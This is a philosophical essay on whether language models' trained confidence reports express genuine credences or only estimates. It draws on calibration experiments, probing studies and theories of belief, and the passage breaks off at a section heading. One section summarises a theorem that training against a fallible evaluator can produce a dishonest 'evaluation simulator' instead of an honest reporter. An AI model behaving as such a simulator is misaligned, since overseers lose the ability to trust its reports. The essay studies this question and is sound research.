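The weakest point of the argument is the word "best" in the first step. An overconfident person's belief is not the best estimate her evidence allows, but it is still her belief. If a credence is the estimate a system relies on, an optimal report might be more accurate than the credence. If a credence is the best estimate the system could compute, no system could be more confident than its evidence warrants. A defender could instead say that a credence is the best estimate the system has computed and can use. The estimate in an optimal report would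 then count as a credence, but perhaps only once the network has computed it.

Some philosophers would also reject the step from information to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough for believing, and that even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. Functionalists can accept both points because they require the information to play the right role, but they then need evidence that it does.

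### The argument from limits

The credence view also fits the fact that an optimal report between 0 and 1 reflects the predictor's limits. Suppose two networks both answer "form" to the question about the hare's nest, but one has learned much more natural history. Their optimal reports might be 95% and 70%. The reports differ because of what each network knows and can work out, and a credence should depend on its holder in the same way.

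An experiment in *ConfTuner* helps to show whose credence an optimal report would express. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. On HotpotQA, Llama's ratings had a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. On the credence view, Llama's ratings are Llama's credences about GPT-4o's answers, and they reflect Llama's ignorance. It would be odd to call them GPT-4o's credences.

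But a number can reflect a device's limits without being its degree of belief. If fires cause 20% of a smoke alarm's warnings and burnt toast causes the rest, the 20% reflects the alarm's inability to tell the two apart, but nobody thinks the alarm is 20% confident that there is a fire. So the argument from limits supports the view only if we have other reasons to think the network has beliefs.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs. Their main worry is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it harder to explain that behaviour by a stable set of beliefs and goals. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) chooses the theory most favourable to the models and still finds that they have only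 a limited range of mental states.

### Training does not pay a believer

The elicitation theorem assumes an agent who responds to a payment, but a network in training may not be such an agent. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe their method as a betting game, but their prompt asks the model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 10 and doesn't mention a reward. In principle, training could produce excellent reports from a network that had no beliefs.

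Defenders of the credence view can reply that selection is one way of producing beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier with some grasp of physics, so training on text can select for networks that keep track of the world. Similarly, a network scored on its confidence does better if it keeps track of whether its answers are right. Some philosophers even think that an internal state represents something only if selection gave it that function. For a dispositionalist, how a state arose doesn't matter as long as it now guides behaviour.

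If training produces a general state of this kind, it should affect more than the format used in training. Li and colleagues trained Llama to give percentages and then asked it to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The trained model gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 65% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the untrained model. They also asked the model to express its uncertainty in its own words, and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into numbers. The figures for this test were 68% and 62%.

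Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar transfer between subjects. After training on trivia, their model's figure for medical exam questions rose from 51% to 66%, while a probe trained on the same trivia reached only 55%. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only which kinds of trivia question it tended to get wrong.

But the transfer has limits. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school maths problems, it became slightly worse at separating its correct and incorrect answers on HotpotQA, falling from 69% to 66%. If training only taught a model to report a general belief about its answers, the choice of training questions should matter less than this.

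Even if the reply succeeds, the functionalist can no longer say that the scoring rule draws out a belief the model already had. In *Rewarding Doubt*, most of the model's confidence reports before training were 8 or higher out of 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that the model had information about its likely mistakes but struggled to use it. By the functionalist's own definition, information that guided nothing was not yet a credence.

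Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Training the language model itself gave a somewhat lower average calibration error (0.11) than training only a final layer to read its existing activations (0.13). They suggest that the model learns to preserve information about confidence that it would otherwise have lost. The credence view is therefore more plausible if it says that training forms a credence than if it says that training elicits one that was already there.

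### When the answer ignores what the report uses

The quiz model raises a harder problem. For a strongly recalled answer of type B, the answer process has a credence of 0.8, but the report that also uses the question type is 0.65. These can't both be the model's credence in that answer at the same time.

*Rewarding Doubt* uses a training method that could easily lead a model to use information in its confidence reports that it doesn't use in its answers. The model generated its answers first, and training then treated them as fixed and rewarded only the reports. Accuracy was 63.1% both before and after training, although the reports became much better at identifying mistakes. This doesn't prove that the model left useful information out of its answers, but the reward gave it no incentive to include what it had learned to use in its reports.

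The natural reply is that the credence belongs to the whole system. Suppose someone immediately names Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, then remembers that she often confuses capitals with largest cities, and says she is 60% sure. We would normally take 60% to be her credence, and her initial feeling of certainty to be one of the things it was based on. Likewise, the quiz model's credence would be 0.65, and the 0.8 would be a signal in one part of the model.

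Anyone who gives this reply must say what the whole system is, because the same trained network can take part in many conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, and he credits it with "quasi-beliefs". Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence that a conversation is a sensible unit. They had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage came before them. Beliefs can evidently change as a model writes, so a system's credence when it reports may differ from its credence when it answered.

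A change in the system's credence after it answers would explain some of the gaps between answers and reports. But if the information was available all along, the whole-system reply implies that an answer can fail to reflect the system's credence. Suppose the quiz model's answer process gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but the estimate used for reports gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The model would then give the first answer and report 40% confidence in it, even though, according to that reply, the system as a whole had higher credence in the second.

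People sometimes act against their better judgement too, so one such case would not refute the view. But if it happened regularly, the reported credence would predict the system's answers poorly, and the interpretationist attributes credences in order to predict behaviour. Wilder says that a belief should summarise all the information an agent *has*, whereas the formal condition that he and Smolin adopt covers only the information it *uses* in its decisions. The whole-system reply relies on the first standard, while a test based on the model's answers applies the second.

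Training the answer and the report together should reduce the conflict. If the estimates used for reports are accurate, the reward used by Damani and colleagues would average 0.36 for giving the second answer with 60% confidence and 0.16 for giving the first with 40%. An optimal model that could make this comparison would give the second answer.

A model can also use its report to reconsider an answer. Li and colleagues told models to revise any answer to which they had assigned less than 50% confidence, and the model trained with their loss improved its accuracy more than the comparison models did. The report could therefore guide a later answer, as the functionalist requires. But the confidence was already written in the text and the prompt stated the rule, so another model could have followed the same instruction without sharing the credence.

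## The view that an optimal report is only an estimate from available information

Suppose engineers build a weather instrument that measures air pressure and humidity and displays the chance of rain. They adjust its settings to minimise the Brier loss over ten years of records. In those records, rain followed 70% of the readings with low pressure and high humidity, so the instrument displays 70% whenever those readings occur. This is its optimal report by the training theorem. The theorem involves only features, outcomes and a loss, so 70% would also be the optimal report for a language model with the same features.

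On the estimate view, the 70% that a language model reports for its answer that a hare's nest is called a "form" estimates how often answers with certain features are correct. Being optimal doesn't make that number express a credence. Suppose researchers copied the activations behind the report into a separate classifier and trained it on the same graded answers with the same loss. If the classifier could compute the same functions, its optimal report would also be 70%. But there is little reason to say that the classifier has a credence about hares' nests, because it had no part in choosing the answer and its output guides nothing else.

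The comparison doesn't show that language models lack credences. A meteorologist who sees the same two readings might have credence 0.7 in rain, and she would still have it even if the instrument next to her displayed 70%. To show that models lack credences, a defender of the estimate view has to explain how a credence differs from the best estimate from the evidence.

### Credence and evidential support

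Many philosophers distinguish a person's credence in a claim from how strongly the evidence supports it. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, describes support as a relation between propositions that doesn't depend on anyone's mind. If B supports A to degree 0.7, then someone whose total evidence is B ought to be 70% confident of A, but B would support A to that degree even if nobody had ever thought about either proposition.

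Climenhaga leaves open what support is, but mentions, without endorsing it, the view that support is the frequency with which claims like A are true when claims like B are true. An optimal report estimates a very similar frequency, which is how often answers like the one given are correct when the available features are similar.

In the 2026 blog post *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the founders of Bayesianism disagreed about how closely credence should follow evidential support. Rudolf Carnap thought that an ideal agent's credences would match the support of the evidence, whereas Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Jeffrey did not. Carnap's position is now popular among Bayesians. But according to Schwarz, even Carnap was saying what credences ought to be, and no Bayesian ever thought that credence and evidential support were the same by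 definition.

There is also a technical reason to distinguish degrees of belief from degrees of support. Hawthorne (2005) argues in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support* that Bayesians need the former for the theory of decisions and the latter for the theory of evidence, and that using one notion for both leads to the "problem of old evidence". Suppose a detective has known for a week that the suspect's boots were muddy. Her credence in this is already 1, so conditioning on it again changes none of her other credences. If support were just this change in her credences, the mud would not support the suspect's guilt.

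The papers that Schwarz disputes tie credence more closely to support. In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson (2020) defend the view that having credence 0.6 in rain is believing that rain is 60% likely, though only one of them accepts it. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) develop a version in which the belief is about evidential probability. In their example, a fair coin toss decides whether the next toss will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. After the first toss, the objective chance of heads on the second is 0 or 1, much as a model's answer is already right or wrong. For someone who hasn't seen the first result, the evidential probability is ½, but Buchanan and Dogramaci say that person's subjective probability "could be anything at all".

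So even on this view, credence and support can differ, because a belief about support can be mistaken. The evidence might support "form" to degree 0.7 even if the model doesn't believe that it does.

Schwarz thinks the connection between credences and beliefs about evidential probability is looser still. Someone might accept bets on a claim and say she is confident of it, yet judge it improbable on her evidence. She may be irrational, but the description makes sense, which it wouldn't if credences were by definition beliefs about evidential probability.

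Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that such a person can even be rational. A scientist builds an exact duplicate of her own brain in a vat and switches it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories, so on some common assumptions her evidence no longer favours the hypothesis that she is the scientist over the hypothesis that she is the duplicate. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident that she is the scientist, because she has learned nothing that she previously considered relevant. Many philosophers would reject this verdict, but to do so they must understand what it would be for her credence to stay near 1 while the support fell to ½. The estimate view requires only that this possibility be intelligible.

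### Reporting the evidence without believing it

A person can also report what the evidence supports while believing something else. Tebben's *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of Stella, a schoolteacher who believes in creationism as a matter of faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. She therefore tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it.

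Suppose someone asks Stella for the probability of a claim. Her credence in it is 0.05, but the evidence supports it to degree 0.99. If she is paid by the Brier rule and wants only to score well, she will report 0.05, as the elicitation theorem implies.

If an instructor instead used an answer key to correct her stated probabilities for thousands of scientific claims until they scored as well as possible, she would learn to say 0.99. Her beliefs might also change, but her score would be just as good if they didn't. Training a network is more like this second procedure.

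Tebben describes experiments in which John Turri gave people stories like Stella's. Most participants thought the speaker believed her statement, even when the story said she did not. Tebben replies that these participants rejected part of the story, and that a person like Stella may be rare but is possible. This seems right, though Turri's results suggest that we ordinarily treat a sincere statement based on evidence as a sign of belief. We could find out whether Stella believes her statement by looking at what else she does, such as how she prays and what she teaches her own children. To find out whether a language model's report expresses its credence, we would similarly need to look beyond the report.

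### What shared activations establish

The functionalist argument for the credence view relies on the fact that a network computes its answer and its report from the same activations. This shows that both computations have access to the same information, but not that the report describes the state that produced the answer. In many cars, a computer calculates both speed and total distance from one sensor that counts wheel turns, but we can't tell from a total of 60,000 miles how fast the car is going.

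The quiz model illustrates the same point. Suppose the answer process and the part of the network that computes the report both receive activations encoding recall strength and question type, but the answer process uses only recall and the report uses only type. Changing recall from strong to weak would lower the credence from 0.8 to 0.4 without affecting the report, and changing the type from A to B would lower the report from 0.75 to 0.45 without affecting the credence. These results would hold however many layers of shared computation produced the activations.

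Training probably wouldn't leave a capable network in this condition, because a report that also used recall would score better. The report would then depend causally on the state that fixes the credence, which is a concession to the credence view. But it would still be an estimate of whether the answer is correct, with recall as one of its inputs. Similarly, a doctor might consider a patient's optimism when estimating his chance of recovery, but her estimate would not be a report of how optimistic he is.

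The information in the activations might not come from a belief. Probes can use the activations a sentence produces to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true, which is some evidence that networks represent truth. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also succeed if the strength of a network's desires about the sentences happened to correlate with their truth. The example is far-fetched, but it shows why finding information about correctness inside a network is only a first step towards finding a credence.

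### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

On the estimate view, good scores don't reveal which internal state produced a report. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honest answers. They study a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021, which is how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe.

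They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows that show what affects what. Some variables describe the environment, one is the agent's decision, and one is its reward. The agent has a subjective model, its own version of the diagram, which may be wrong. Its beliefs are the probabilities this model gives, conditional on what the agent observes. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one under this model, and truthful if it is correct.

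Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, the reporter may be able to infer the answer, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine to check it against. They can only reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess. An agent might therefore learn to predict the evaluator's verdict, and Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator".

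They make several assumptions. The agent's model contains the same variables as the world, and the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Agents also make the best possible use of their models. The central theorem then has four conditions:

1. The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
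3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
4. The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in the training situations, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an agent that aims at the truth with one that aims at the evaluator's verdict. Both give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward, and their answers differ only when the evaluator is wrong. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training are predictable, then for a broad class of environments, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

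The central theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because it shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. The proof also relies heavily on the fourth condition, which assumes that training could produce any optimal agent. Given that assumption, it only remains to show that one of those agents is dishonest. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and might favour honest ones.

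*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a method in which a predictor uses the same language for observations and hidden variables, and must state which hidden variables its explanations rely on. Training penalises the predictor if the probabilities it gives these statements are inconsistent with one another, so it would be penalised for a plausible explanation that didn't support its conclusion. However, the penalty applies only to knowledge that the predictor can put into words, and a set of reports could be perfectly consistent while expressing evidential support instead of credence.

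### Reports scored on checkable answers

The theorem doesn't apply directly to trained confidence reports. Friedl and colleagues say that their agents assert a single best guess, whereas a proper scoring rule is for agents that state probabilities. They also assume that agents make the best use of their models, which leaves out the computational limits that can make 70% the best report for "form".

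Checkable answers remove much of the problem. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who is rewarded for each decision that an infallible video review later judges correct. The referee does best to call what he thinks most likely, so the reward encourages honesty. Likewise, if the answer key for a set of trivia questions is always right, a model gains nothing by predicting the key instead of the truth.

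Real answer keys contain errors, and a scoring rule then rewards predicting the key rather than the truth. Suppose that 90% of a certain kind of answer are correct, but the grader rejects a third of the correct ones because of their unusual wording and never accepts a wrong one. The optimal report for these answers is then 60%. This is the probability version of the theorem about predictable mistakes.

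The reasoning behind the central theorem still applies if the answer key is perfect. Suppose that, in training, a model has strong recall for every popular topic and answers 80% of those questions correctly, but has weak recall for every obscure topic and answers 40% of those correctly. One network could report 0.8 or 0.4 using the strength of its recall, and another could do so using only the topic's popularity. Both would get the same score on every training question. Their reports would differ only later, for example on an obscure topic that the model knew well, where the first would report 0.8 and the second 0.4. Developers therefore cannot tell from the training scores alone which network they have trained.

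Another theorem in the paper, which Friedl and colleagues take from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, supports the credence view. Under this theorem, the closer an agent comes to behaving optimally under every possible change to its environment, the closer its subjective model comes to the true one. For a nearly optimal agent, credence and optimal report would nearly coincide. But this is a very high standard, and the theorem covers agents with a single subjective model, not a network that uses one set of features to answer and another to report.

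### Whether the credence is hidden

Critics of the estimate view can object that it assumes a hidden belief with no observable consequences. If a report is accurate, uses all the available information and carries over to new formats, it is hard to see what would make some other number the model's real credence.

Defenders of the estimate view can reasonably reply that a credence is the state that guides the model's answer and its later choices. Keeling and Street distinguish accounts on which credences help cause behaviour from accounts on which we derive credences from an agent's choices. A credence that made no difference to behaviour would fit neither kind of account.

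In the quiz example, the two views predict different choices. Take a strongly recalled answer of type B, for which the answer process's credence is 0.8 and the optimal report is 0.65. Suppose the model can submit or withhold its answer, gaining 1 point if it submits a correct answer and losing k points if it submits a wrong one. Submitting is worthwhile if the probability of being correct is greater than k/(1 + k). A model guided by 0.8 should therefore submit if the penalty is below 4 points, and a model guided by 0.65 should submit only if it is below about 1.9. At a penalty of 3 points, only the first would submit. Researchers could also alter the activations that encode recall and check whether the model's choices change while its report stays the same.

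The answer itself is less informative than these choices. A model that answers "form" must in some sense have ranked it first, but it would give the same answer whether it assigned 0.8 to "form" and 0.1 to the next most likely answer, or 0.4 and 0.3. So researchers who look only at answers can find the state that ranks them without finding a degree of belief.

A defender of the estimate view could still explain away any result. Tebben discusses acceptance, a willingness to use a claim as a premise in reasoning whether or not one believes it. If a model's choices followed its reports, the defender could say that the model merely accepted the reported number. This would be reasonable if the model followed the number only after writing it down, since it might do the same with a number somebody else had written. But if its choices matched the number it would have reported even when it had not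 reported one, positing a separate credence would explain nothing further, and the defender should concede that the report expresses the model's credence.

The estimate view faces a harder case when the model's answers depend on recall alone but its decisions about whether to submit them follow the report. If credence is defined as the state that guides both, neither 0.8 nor 0.65 would count as the model's credence in this case.

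## The view that neural networks allow no sharp distinction

When one state determines a model's answers and another determines whether it submits them, we need a reason to call either one the model's credence. On another view of trained reports, this situation is normal for neural networks. Asking whether a report matches the model's credence assumes that the model has exactly one credence in each answer, but a network has several candidates.

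### Five candidates for one answer

Suppose a model answers "form" to the question about the hare's nest. Researchers can measure its confidence in at least five ways, and might get the following results (the numbers are invented):

- The network gives the tokens of "form" a probability of 0.45.
- The model gives this answer, in one wording or another, in 62 of 100 repeated samples.
- It states a confidence of 90%.
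- A probe trained on its activations gives a probability of 0.7.
- When a correct answer earns 1 point, the model submits "form" if a mistake costs 1 point and withholds it if a mistake costs 2. This implies a probability between 1/2 and 2/3.

These could be five inaccurate readings of one credence. If so, an answer that scores high on one method should usually score high on the others, just as inaccurate thermometers in the same room all show a rise when the heating comes on. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that verbal confidence often fails this test.

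### How far the measurements diverge

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three of these measurements in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using six sets of 500 factual questions or maths problems. For each question they recorded the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and the reading of a probe trained to predict that agreement. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's reading was only 0.086. The probe predicted the agreement among sampled answers moderately well in most cases, as it was trained to do.

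Different ways of asking for confidence also gave different results. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 2 for a wrong one. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Under that scoring, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above two thirds. The model stated a confidence of at least 90% in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet it passed on 26.8% of those questions.

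Low correlations don't prove that a model has several credences. If a model says "90%" or more about nearly everything, its reports can't correlate strongly with any other measurement, even if there is a single credence behind them. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results this way, describing verbal confidence as a "lossy channel" in which many internal states produce the same few high scores. They found an average correlation of 0.135 on individual questions, and 0.48 when they compared average confidence across combinations of task, model and prompt. But among models trained to follow instructions, even these averages were uncorrelated.

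When Zhang and colleagues also added criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt, the models stated higher confidence, and that confidence was less closely related to the token probabilities. So something other than the state behind those probabilities influences the report. Again, the models could still have a single credence, just as an employee may sound more certain in front of a harsh manager without becoming more certain.

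Token probabilities are just as sensitive to the prompt. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the change in preceding text that raised the token scores so much also changed how those scores ranked the answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher token score 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the prompt that had produced the answers. The figure for verbal confidence was 70%. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change clearly reversed whether token scores or verbal confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Kim and Kang conclude that no context gives a neutral token score.

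A probe's accuracy depends on its type and the layer it reads. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), simple probes can distinguish true statements from false ones in a network's early to middle layers, with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information either disappears or takes a form that these probes can't read. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 32% accuracy, while an attention probe, which learns what tokens to read from, reached 88%.

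Probe readings also change with the surrounding text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found this for directions in the activations that predict whether a sentence is true. This needn't be a fault, because a credence should change with the evidence, but it means that a reading applies to a model processing a particular text, not to the model in general.

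The three studies that compared verbal confidence with other measurements asked models for their confidence without first training them to report it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results suggest that training can make reports much more informative about correctness, so trained reports may disagree less with the other measurements.

### Choosing one measurement

Perhaps one of the five measurements gives the credence and the others are distorted. Keeling and Street consider several of these measurements while defending three claims about the credences that researchers attribute to language models.

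Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about a film, so it can't be shorthand for a next-token probability. Many researchers also say they aim to make models honest about their internal states, so they want more than a useful number.

The metaphysical claim is that language models may plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Some models can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this ability, but so might learned statistical patterns in text. Even if a model represents some claims as true, it might not represent claims as more or less probable.

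The epistemic claim is that current methods might fail to measure a model's credences even if it has them. For example, how often a model repeats an answer depends on the temperature, which controls how varied its output is. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If "form" has probability 0.7 at temperature 1 and the only other possible token has 0.3, the model will output "form" about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. Because the user chooses the temperature, Keeling and Street suggest using the value from training, which is typically 1, and sampling from the full distribution. They still see no positive reason to assume that the resulting frequencies reveal a credence.

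Token probabilities have a different problem. They belong to words, whereas credences are about claims. Suppose we ask a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and take the probability of "Yes" as its credence. This leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". We could add up the probabilities of all the affirmative words, but some probability also goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no won't add up to 1. Dividing the affirmative total by the combined total for yes and no fixes this, but ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure". Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The probabilities can also change when the question is reworded.

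These objections are compatible with the network having a single credence that nobody yet knows how to measure. But they rule out the simplest way to choose among the candidates, which is to treat the network's output probabilities as its credences.

### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) start with what beliefs do and look for an internal state that does it, rather than starting with a measurement. They doubt that a model's behaviour is enough to identify its beliefs. Even offering it money under the Brier rule wouldn't help, because the model can't receive the money and might not want it. Their earlier paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, argues that asking a model for its beliefs is also insufficient, partly because it may answer without using the relevant internal state.

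Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it has accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and we can apply them to the state that produces a scored report.

Accuracy requires good scores on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein measure this with a strictly proper scoring rule, so a report trained on such a rule should do well, at least on questions like those in its training. But many other properties correlate with truth in a typical dataset, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. A report trained on a scoring rule could similarly be accurate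 because it tracks how popular the topic is.

A coherent set of credences obeys the laws of probability and doesn't depend on how a claim is worded. If a model is 70% confident that "form" is correct, it should be 30% confident that "form" is wrong. Training on a scoring rule doesn't directly reward this consistency if the model only rates its answers in one format. The confidence that prompted models report can also depend on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to trivia questions, the models were on average 0.114 more confident in the dataset's standard form of an answer than in the first alternative it listed.

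A state has uniformity if researchers can read it in the same way across subjects. We can read a stated percentage in the same way on any subject, but the state that produces it might differ, such as recall strength for trivia and the length of the working for maths. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a pragmatic requirement because it partly depends on the available tools. For example, a representation that moves between layers might look disorganised now but uniform once researchers can predict where to find it. That discovery wouldn't change the network, so uniformity seems better treated as evidence that we have found a credence than as a condition for the network having one.

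Finally, the model must use the state as a belief when working out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy walk. If researchers alter its representation of the claim that umbrellas keep people dry, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence it was using the representation. A scoring rule doesn't require the state behind a report to affect anything except the report.

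The criteria can therefore favour different states in the same network. In the quiz example, the estimate that combines recall and question type is more accurate than the one based on recall alone. But if only recall guides the answers, the recall estimate may better meet the use criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how to weigh one criterion against another, so their account doesn't always identify a single credence.

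In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested the four criteria with linear probes. They probed the activations that pass from layer to layer and the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some functionalist theories.

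This is evidence against the idea that networks contain nothing like a belief. It doesn't settle which state a scored report expresses, because the probes targeted the truth of statements rather than the model's confidence in its own answers. The results were particularly good for single heads, which could make a belief easier to locate. But a network has many heads, and several might meet the criteria to different degrees.

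### Which attitude, and which behaviour

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to understand a network we have to know its attitudes as well as the claims it represents. The system could believe a claim, want to make it true, or only be supposing it. So even if researchers found that a model's activations represented the claim that "form" is correct, along with the number 0.7, they would still have to show that the number was a credence.

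Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a particular time. In a network, the parameters would encode the dispositional attitudes and the activations the occurrent ones. This distinction removes some of the apparent conflict between the five measurements. If a user has just given a model good reasons to doubt its answer, the model's occurrent credence may be lower than if it had been asked only the question, and neither credence has to be a mistake.

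Chalmers expects that we will have to refine everyday terms such as "belief", or replace them with more general ones that don't require a mind. Researchers could then define one attitude by its role in choosing answers and another by its role in reporting confidence, without deciding which is the real credence. But general terms apply very widely. Chalmers thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. If such a representation were enough for a credence, the weather instrument's 70% would express one too, and we would learn very little about a language model by saying that its report expresses a credence.

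In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt Dennett's narrower account, which ties belief to what helps us predict behaviour. If we know what an animal wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt.

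In ordinary conversation, a language model's speech is also hard to separate from its actions. If a man tells us that the ice is safe but walks around the lake, we conclude that he doesn't believe it. When a chat model answers "form" and then reports 20% confidence, both are text, and neither is obviously an action that shows what the model believed when it produced the other. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that work as agents, because an agent may act in a way that contradicts what it says. If an agent reports 95% confidence in a piece of code and then runs every available test, that is some evidence that its credence is lower, though it might also be following instructions to test everything.

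Behaviour may still not settle exactly what a system believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. Does this person believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface? Several answers might predict the same behaviour, and there may be no deeper fact about which is right. But they don't conclude that beliefs are meaningless, since the person clearly doesn't believe that the keycard is at the office.

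### No fact, several credences or a vague boundary

These difficulties might lead us to conclude that there is no fact about what a model's credence is, that the model has several credences, or that the boundary between credences and other estimates is vague. We can test each thesis on a case where the report seems clearly not to express the credence. Suppose that the version of the quiz model that answers from recall and reports from question type also decides whether to submit answers based only on recall. If researchers weaken its recall of a type A answer, the model withholds the answer when the penalty for a mistake is high, but it still reports 75%.

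This case is a problem for the thesis that there is no fact about the model's credence. If we attribute a credence of 0.75 to the altered model, we will expect it to submit answers that it withholds. Attributing 0.4 predicts its choices better. A defender could reply that there are facts about what each state does, but no further fact about which state should be called "credence". That may be right, but it makes the thesis much less radical, because we can still find out whether the report depends on the state that guides the model's choices.

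The thesis is more plausible for small differences, since perhaps nothing a model does would distinguish a credence of 0.70 from one of 0.72. It is also plausible for very inconsistent models, such as those whose numerical confidence hardly correlated with their decisions to answer or pass. But such models may instead have no credences about their answers at all, in which case the question of whether their reports express their credences would have a definite negative answer.

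If a model can have several credences, the altered quiz model might have a credence of 0.4 that guides its choices and another of 0.75 that it reports. People sometimes seem divided in this way, as when someone sincerely says she is sure she locked the door and then goes back to check. But a state that affects nothing except a report hardly counts as a second credence. Otherwise every report would express some credence, however the network produced it. To support the thesis, we would need to find two states that each guide a range of behaviour, such as one that guides answers and bets and another that guides reports, requests for help and decisions to look something up.

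Smolin and Wilder found no sign of a second hidden number in the most capable models they tested, which counts against this thesis for credences about events outside the model. But a model might have one credence about a patient's illness and still use different estimates of its own reliability when it answers and when it reports.

The thesis that the boundary is vague is the easiest to reconcile with the altered quiz model. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Likewise, the quiz model's report clearly doesn't express the state that guides its choices. A report would clearly express such a state if the two rose and fell together by the same amount across many subjects and formats, and if the state also guided the model's bets and decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein's graded criteria fit this thesis well.

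Vagueness therefore doesn't remove the distinction between expressing a credence and estimating from the available information, although some reports will fall in between. Suppose that weakening recall lowers the credence that guides the network's choices by 0.4 and the report by 0.1. The report depends partly on the credence and partly on other features of the question, such as its type. We could call it a poor expression of the credence or an estimate that uses the credence as evidence, and the choice between these descriptions needn't imply any difference in what the network does.

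## Whether an outside predictor can do as well as the model's own report

A confidence report can draw on both public information and information that only the model has. In the quiz example, anyone who reads a question can see whether it involves an easily confused name, but the strength of the model's recall is hidden in its activations. If accurate reports depend on the strength of recall, an outsider who sees only the question and the answer should be worse than the model at predicting the model's mistakes. If the outsider does equally well, the model could have achieved its score without using any private information.

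Privileged information is information about a model's correctness that its activations contain and an outside predictor cannot recover. Researchers have looked for it in trained reports, in models that learn to predict one another, and in the activations.

### What RLCR rewards

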